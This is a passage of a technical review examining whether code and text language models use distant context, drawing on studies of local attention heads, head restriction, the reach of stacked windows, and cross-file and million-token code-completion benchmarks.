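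A model can find the right text and still fail to use it. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of links in a network and asked it to follow a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the share of steps it got right fell from over 90% to about 20%. A selected 1–2% of heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but they gave it much less attention than before.

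Ye and colleagues then used these heads to choose important tokens and increased every head's attention to them. The method adds $\log\beta$ to a chosen token's raw score, which multiplies its exponential in the softmax by $\beta$. If the chosen tokens have 2% of a head's attention and $\beta$ is 3, their share rises to 5.8%. The method raised scores on two difficult tests with 128,000-token inputs by up to 25% of their original values. This improvement agrees with Tian and Zhang's results for code generation.

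### Whether local heads can safely lose distant text

Ghaddar and colleagues tested whether heads that attend almost entirely to recent text can safely be prevented from attending to anything else. They restricted heads in Qwen3 models, which are general text models, to the latest 1,024 tokens. The tests included texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with facts planted in them. Heads in Qwen3-8B share keys and values in groups of four, so all four heads in a group had to be restricted or left alone together.

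The table compares four ways to choose the heads. The unrestricted Qwen3-8B scored 99.1.

| Heads restricted first | 25% restricted | 50% restricted | 75% restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest locality score | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 |
| Highest locality score, weighted by effect on errors | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 |
| Least attention to earlier copies of repeated text | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Chosen by trial and error (BOSCH) | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 |

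Ranking heads by locality works fairly well when a quarter of them are restricted, but fails badly at three quarters. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, it already fails at one half, scoring 12.3 against 78.3 for BOSCH.

The measure in the second row of the table helps explain why. Like the locality score, it measures how much of a head's attention falls inside the window, but it gives more importance to attention weights that would affect the model's errors more. This change alone raises the score from 22.6 to 63.4 when three quarters of the heads are restricted, so the locality score's main weakness must be that it treats all attention as equally useful.

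Suppose one head gives 99% of its attention to recent text and 1% to relevant definitions thousands of tokens earlier. A second head gives 60% to recent text and 40% to a sink at the start of the file. Choosing heads by locality score would restrict the first before the second, although only the first retrieves useful information from a distance. Restricting the second could still do some harm, because sinks can also have a function.

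BOSCH avoids this problem by testing combinations of heads. It first measures how sensitive each layer is to restriction, then gives each layer a quota, and finally searches for the best heads across several layers at once. The search uses 64 texts with planted facts. These resemble the test, which could give BOSCH an advantage, but it also does better on a broader set of long-text tasks. With half the heads of Qwen3-8B restricted, BOSCH scored 41.8 and the locality ranking 33.0, compared with 57.1 for the original model.

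Ghaddar and colleagues argue that no fixed ranking of heads can work well, because restricting some heads changes how much the model depends on the others. When the target was raised from a quarter of the heads in Qwen3-8B to half, BOSCH left unrestricted about 26% of the heads it had restricted at the lower target. Swapping such heads into the larger set, in place of randomly chosen ones, lowered the score from 90.3 to 79.5.

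This is weaker evidence than it seems. BOSCH had selected the larger set because it worked well, so almost any random change could lower the score. The search also tests only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and might choose different heads if run twice with the same target. Repeating the search and swapping in randomly chosen heads would show how much of the effect comes from heads changing their roles.

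Training can also change which heads a model needs. After restricting three quarters of the heads, Ghaddar and colleagues trained the models on another 2.5 billion tokens. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models regained almost all of their ability to recall planted facts. A head that seems essential right after the restriction may therefore be replaceable if further training adjusts the rest of the model.

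The detailed results for code completion are very different from those for planted facts. They come from two collections of code-completion problems:

| Qwen3-8B | Planted facts, 25% restricted | Code completion, 25% restricted | Planted facts, 50% restricted | Code completion, 50% restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest locality score | 95.8 | 33.9 | 84.4 | 23.6 |
| Whole layers at regular intervals | 72.9 | 64.2 | 19.0 | 53.7 |
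| BOSCH | 98.9 | 59.8 | 90.3 | 54.0 |

Restricting a quarter of the heads by locality hardly affects the model's recall of planted facts, but halves its code-completion score from the unrestricted 66.6. Restricting whole layers at regular intervals harms recall much more than code completion. Heads chosen because they matter for recalling planted facts may therefore not be the ones that matter most for code.

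The code scores are also too erratic to measure long-range attention alone. With BOSCH, the score rises from 32.6 to 43.2 when the restricted share increases from 75% to 87.5%, even though the model can then attend to less of the distant text. Something other than missing information must be affecting the results, such as a disruption to how the model formats its answers. Planting a needed definition at different distances in real source files would test much more clearly which heads code completion depends on.

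## What local attention implies about the context a model uses

Local attention doesn't show that a model uses only nearby code. Information from distant code can reach a token through several layers, and whether a program works can depend on a distant definition that receives almost no attention on average. Experiments that change the input give better evidence. In most of them, relevant code from further away improved the results, though sometimes by only one or two percentage points.

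### From local attention to local use

The argument that a model uses only nearby code has three steps:

1. Most attention falls on nearby tokens.
2. A token that attends to its neighbours receives information only about nearby code.
3. Code that receives little attention on average has little effect on what the model writes.

The first step has some support. *LongCoder* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured attention in CodeGPT, a small generative model, on 100 Python examples. Averaged over all layers, more than 90% of the attention fell within a 256-token window. This is strong evidence of locality only if the examples were long, and the paper doesn't give their length. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would put about 85% of it inside this window on a 512-token input, but only 60% on a 1,024-token input.

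The other two steps don't hold in general.

### How far information can travel

Suppose every head in an encoder model attends only to the current token and one neighbour on each side. After the first layer, the vector of token 50 can contain information about tokens 49 to 51. In the second layer, token 50 attends to token 51, whose vector can already contain information about token 52. Each layer adds one token in each direction, so after 12 layers the vector of token 50 can contain information about tokens 38 to 62.

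A generative model extends its reach only backwards. With a window of $w$ tokens, including the current one, each layer adds $w-1$ earlier tokens, and $L$ layers reach

$$R=L(w-1)$$

tokens back.

| Layers | Window | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 256 | 3,060 |
| 24 | 256 | 6,120 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 32,736 |

The average Python file on GitHub has 2,090 tokens, according to Guo and colleagues, so a 12-layer model with a 256-token window could carry information from the beginning of such a file to the end. Likewise, the Java BERT model gives 30% of its attention to neighbouring tokens but can still use more than a few tokens of context. Its heads can also attend directly to any token, as retrieval heads do in larger models.

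The formula gives the greatest possible reach, but a model may use much less because information can be lost at each step. If each of 12 steps passed on 30% of the information, about one part in two million would arrive. If each passed on 90%, 28% would arrive. These products are only a rough guide, because layers transform the vectors as well as mixing them, and information can take many routes at once. But they show why a long series of steps that each pass on little information is unlikely to be useful. Guo and colleagues give the same reason for adding tokens that every token in the file can attend to.

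They tested whether a longer context helps in practice by comparing UniXcoder, which could read 512 tokens, with a version that used a sliding window on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. The proportion of lines completed exactly rose by 0.2 percentage points in Python, 0.9 in Java and 1.8 in C#. The sliding-window version also had about 24 million more parameters, so these small gains may not come entirely from the longer context.

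### A definition that decides one token in a hundred

The third step of the argument fails when only a few tokens depend on distant code but those tokens can't be predicted without it. Suppose a file imports a function called `now_utc`, and 3,000 tokens later a model with 144 heads writes a 100-token function that has to call it. Nearby code is enough to predict 99 of the tokens. For the remaining one, the name `now_utc`, a single head puts 80% of its attention on the import.

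A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so worse predictions have higher loss. Suppose a model predicts 100 tokens, one of which is an imported name. It gives the correct name a probability of 90% if it can read the import and 10% if it can't. The average loss on the other 99 tokens is 0.5, because a programmer could write many of them in several equally good ways.

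| | With the import | Without the import |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the import | 0.006% | 0% |
| Loss on the function's name | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Average loss over 100 tokens | 0.496 | 0.518 |
| Chance that the program works | 90% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the other 99 tokens cause no errors. The import receives 0.006% of the attention, and losing it raises the average loss by only 4%, yet the program will probably fail. A test that scored randomly chosen tokens would also show little difference.

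Guo and colleagues give a similar example from a real file, where OpenAI's Codex had to call `timestamp_now`, a function imported at the top. Codex wrote the correct call when it could read 2,048 tokens but not when they limited it to 512. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

### What local and global attention can compute

Local attention may be common because it does something that attention to the whole input does badly. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) studied which patterns a transformer can recognise in strings of any length. They compared three designs: one in which every head can attend to all earlier tokens, one in which every head can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, and one with heads of both kinds.

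The table gives results for models that have no information about token positions and whose local heads can attend only to the preceding token. All numbers inside the models have limited precision.

| Pattern | Local only | Global only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string ends with `ab` | yes | no | yes |
| The string begins with `a` | no | yes | yes |
| `ab` occurs somewhere in the string | no | no | yes |
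| All brackets match, with at most two levels of nesting | no | no | no |

The reach formula implies that a purely local model can judge a string only by a fixed number of tokens at its end, so it can't tell how a longer string begins. A global head can detect that an `a` occurred earlier, but without position information it can't tell whether that `a` came immediately before the current token. Recognising `ab` anywhere in a string takes both kinds of head. A local head detects that `b` immediately follows `a`, and a global head carries that information to the end of the string.

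Li and Cotterell prove these results by translating each design into a logic of time. Global attention corresponds to the statement "this was true at some earlier point", and a one-token window to "this was true at the previous point". Wider windows are less powerful in this theory because a head with a four-token window can detect that one of the last four tokens is an `a`, but not which one. However, a model with one-token windows may need up to four layers to match one such head, and suitable position information can remove the advantage of one-token windows.

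The experiments agreed well with the theory. Li and Cotterell trained small models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 500. Without position information, each design learned perfectly only the patterns that the theory allows. Global-only models still did worse than mixed ones when given either of two common position encodings.

Li and Cotterell also trained models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Replacing half the heads with one-token local heads lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on how the model encoded position. They advise caution because the models and the collection were small.

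This suggests that a model with many local heads may still depend heavily on distant code. Local order distinguishes `a - b` from `b - a`, but the line that defines `a` may be far away. However, the theory describes heads that can't attend beyond a window, and CodeBERT and StarCoder2 have heads that may attend further. Ordinary models can also use position information to form previous-token heads, so the theory can't explain why any particular head in these models is local.

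### Three reasons why distant code may add little

Suppose a model's score rises by one point when it can read another 10,000 tokens of code. There are at least three possible explanations for such a small gain:

- The model ignores distant code, even when it needs it.
- The task rarely needs distant code, so even a perfect model would gain little.
- Irrelevant text interferes, and the harm it does cancels out most of the benefit of the relevant code.

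Changing the input in different ways can separate them. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Change to the input | Model ignores distant code | Task doesn't need it | Irrelevant text interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the distant definition | no change | no change | score falls |
| Move the definition next to the gap | score rises | no change | score may rise |
| Replace irrelevant code with harmless filler of the same length | no change | no change | score rises |

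The filler has to be as long as the code it replaces, because simply deleting irrelevant code also brings the relevant code closer. A higher score after a deletion could mean either that the deleted code interfered or that the model makes little use of distant code. More than one explanation can hold in the same test, since different tokens need different information.

### Longer inputs from the same file

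Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code*, trained four versions of CuBERT, a 24-layer encoder model for Python, with different limits on the length of the input. They then trained each version on five tasks:

| Task (accuracy) | 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a misused variable | 84.0% | 92.0% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
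| Detecting a wrong operator | 79.3% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Detecting swapped operands | 78.0% | 88.0% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Choosing the right exception type | 62.0% | 72.8% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| Matching a function with its description | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

Longer inputs helped in four of the five tasks. Going from 128 to 256 tokens added 8 to 11 points, but going from 512 to 1,024 added only 0.6 to 2.3, most likely because most functions fit into 512 tokens and the task doesn't need anything more. The large early gains aren't clear evidence that distant context helps either. A short limit can cut off the end of a function, and if the bug is there, the model can't detect it.

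Accuracy at matching descriptions to functions fell by 0.3 points with more code. Kanade and colleagues suggest that this task depends mainly on the description and the function's signature, and that more code dilutes the model's focus. That would be interference, but a very small amount. The fall amounts to about 540 of the 186,698 test examples, too many to be explained by the choice of examples. It could still come from differences in training, because each input length had its own pretrained model and batch size.

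LongCoder tests more directly whether a single trained model uses distant code. Guo and colleagues gave the model a 512-token window and two kinds of token that stay visible beyond it. Up to 64 memory tokens mark lines that import packages or define classes and functions, and up to 16 bridge tokens each collect information from the stretch of code before them. LongCoder can therefore process 4,096 tokens while storing the keys and values of at most 592.

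The task was to complete a randomly chosen line, with about 1,900 tokens of code before it on average. The last column gives the similarity between the model's line and the correct one, averaged over the three languages.

| Version of LongCoder | Python, exact | Java, exact | C#, exact | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.6% | 26.0% | 31.2% | 59.9 |
| No memory tokens | 16.8% | 24.9% | 30.2% | 59.3 |
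| Evenly spaced memory tokens | 17.2% | 25.0% | 30.3% | 59.4 |
| No bridge tokens | 17.5% | 25.9% | 30.8% | 56.2 |
| No code from outside the window | 16.7% | 24.2% | 28.8% | 54.8 |

For the last row, Guo and colleagues trained LongCoder on long inputs and then removed everything outside the window. Exact matches fell by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points, so the model uses distant code. The choice of distant code also matters. In Java and C#, evenly spaced memory tokens were hardly better than none, so nearly all of their benefit came from marking imports and definitions.

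The effect could be small even if LongCoder uses distant code well. If only one line in twenty needed code from outside the window, perfect use of that code could add at most 5 points. Guo and colleagues don't report how many lines needed such code. Scoring those lines separately would show whether the model failed to use relevant code or seldom needed it.

### Code from other files

Code in other files is often further away and less relevant, so interference is a greater risk. In *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 2,655 Python completions that need information from elsewhere in the project. They gave the models either the current file alone, all the project's files in random order, or a selection of the project's code. The selection keeps five highly relevant functions in full and, for a larger group, only the opening lines that give each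 function's name and parameters. It also keeps most of the code in files that the current file imports directly.

| Model (exact matches) | Current file | All files, cut to fit | Selected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 16.7% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 28.1% | 33.9% | 38.5% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 21.9% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 23.0% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| CodeGemma 2B | 20.6% | 26.9% | 30.1% |
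| CodeGemma 7B | 30.6% | 36.7% | 41.2% |

The selection cut the input from over 50,000 tokens to about 8,000 and raised accuracy in every model. The full input didn't fit in any model's context window, though. The windows held 8,160 or 16,352 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues cut off the rest. The selection may therefore have helped by including relevant code that would otherwise have been cut off, as well as by removing distractions.

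Most function bodies seem unnecessary for these completions, but a few are useful. In a related test that kept the opening lines of all functions, adding the bodies of the five most relevant ones raised exact matches by 2.3 to 3.3 points in five of the models. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which gained only 0.2 points. Adding a few retrieved snippets from other files raised its score from 16.7% to 17.3%, but adding all the files lowered it by more than 10 points. The irrelevant code may have interfered, or the model may handle long inputs badly. Filling the same space with harmless text would distinguish between these explanations.

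Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measured the effect of each piece of retrieved code. They took the ten pieces from other files that most resembled the code before the gap, and calculated how much each one changed the probability that StarCoderBase-3B gave to the correct completion. With $L$ for the logarithm of that probability, the intended score is

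$$S=\frac{L_{\text{with}}-L_{\text{without}}}{|L_{\text{without}}|}$$

The printed formula lacks the absolute value, so it would give helpful code a negative score. If a piece of code raises $L$ from −10 to −8.5, it scores 15%. Li and colleagues call a piece helpful if it scores above 10%, harmful if it scores below −5% and neutral in between. Only 15% of the pieces were helpful, while about 79% were neutral and 5.6% were harmful. About half of the completions had no helpful piece.

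| Retrieved code in the input | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| All ten pieces | 47.3% |
| All except neutral pieces | 47.0% |
| Helpful pieces only | 49.5% |
| All except harmful pieces | 50.0% |

The model uses code from other files, since adding all ten pieces raises accuracy by 8 points. Most of the retrieved code makes no difference. Some pieces lower accuracy, but removing them adds less than 3 points. Part of that gain comes from the selection method, because Li and colleagues used the correct answer to decide which pieces were harmful.

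In real use nobody knows the answer in advance, so they trained a filter called CodeFilter to predict which pieces would help. It removed about 80% of the retrieved text. When eight other models could also read the code after the gap, all of them scored higher with the filtered input than with all ten pieces. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score of the eight. Irrelevant code may lower stronger models' scores less, but one model isn't enough to establish that. The retrieved code also came to at most 3,072 tokens, so the study didn't test much longer inputs.

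More context can also help even when it doesn't contain the information a completion needs. Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, tested this in Pharo, a language with only about 2,000 public projects on GitHub. They hid 3 to 10 tokens in code that developers had added to real projects. They then compared four inputs, from the unfinished method alone to the full text of other methods changed in the same commit (a saved set of changes). As a control, they added the same number of random methods from the project. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the completion matches the original, character by character.

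| Added context | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained on Pharo | Qwen3-Coder 480B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 52.5 | 71.0 |
| Method signatures in the same class | 63.9 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Method signatures in the same package | 66.3 | 61.1 | 75.2 |
| Random methods (control) | 65.7 | 62.7 | 75.2 |
| Other methods changed in the same commit | 76.0 | 69.4 | 83.0 |

Methods from the same commit helped most, but random methods produced about a third of that gain in the 7-billion-parameter model and 60% of it in the 480-billion-parameter one. Random methods might help by showing the models how Pharo code looks or how the project names things. So a higher score with more context doesn't by itself show that a model found a particular definition. Claude's results are less reliable because two pairs of rows are identical on both of the study's measures, which suggests a copying error.

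Methods from the same commit may help less in practice, because developers often make similar edits in several places at once, and some of those edits might not exist yet when they ask for a completion. Kier and colleagues suggest that an editor could supply the most recently changed methods instead.

### Inputs of up to a million tokens

A model that accepts a very long input may not work reliably with all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model still reaches a chosen level of reliability on a given kind of task. This length can differ between tasks, because finding one fact is easier than making a change that depends on several files. The same work describes LongCodeU, a 2025 test of nine models with context windows of 128,000 to a million tokens. Performance dropped considerably on inputs longer than 32,000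 tokens, and the models were weakest at understanding how pieces of code relate.

Later results are more mixed. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked models 114 multiple-choice questions about four large Java projects, varying how much code the models were given. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

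| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 512,000 | About 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 74.6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 65.8% | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate with a million tokens as with 32,000. It might find the relevant code equally well at every length, or it might answer many of the questions from general knowledge of Java and these popular projects. Asking the questions without any code would show which. Its accuracy varied more when it had to write the answers itself, from 64.0% at 32,000 tokens to 73.7% at 128,000 and 53.5% at a million.

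Maharaj and colleagues give clearer evidence that some models neglect distant code. They placed the code needed to answer a question at the start, middle or end of unrelated code, and kept the question, the relevant code and the total length the same.

| Model and test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Java, 128,000 tokens, multiple choice | 73.7% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Granite 4 8B, COBOL, 64,000 tokens, written answers | 15.6% | 35.6% | 62.2% |
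| Qwen3 30B Thinking, COBOL, 128,000 tokens, written answers | 69.3% | 65.3% | 70.7% |

Granite answered four times as many questions correctly when the code was at the end as when it was at the start. The task needed that code, and the model could use it at the end, so the low score at the start must come from the code's position. Qwen3 did about equally well in all three cases, so not all transformers have this weakness.

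Maharaj and colleagues also describe the models as brittle when the input contains irrelevant information, but their results support this less well. Llama 3.1's multiple-choice accuracy in Java stayed between 76.3% and 78.1% when they moved an unrelated snippet around a 128,000-token input. They give no score for the same input without the snippet, so the test can't show how much the snippet lowered accuracy.

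Models can also fail when they have all the relevant code and nothing else. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid the expected value in real Python tests and asked seven models to work it out. The answer depended on code in several files. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right on its first attempt 69.1% of the time when the input contained only the files that the test runs. Irrelevant code or a missing file can't easily explain the remaining errors, so the model may have had the information it needed but failed to work out what the program does.

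Some correct answers may not have depended on the code. When the researchers changed the tests' inputs and expected values, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 65.0% and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell from 66.6% to 58.8%. The researchers attribute these drops to memorised answers, though the new tests were also meant to be more complex. Adding retrieved code didn't reliably help. Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B did worse when the input grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, which they attribute to irrelevant text.
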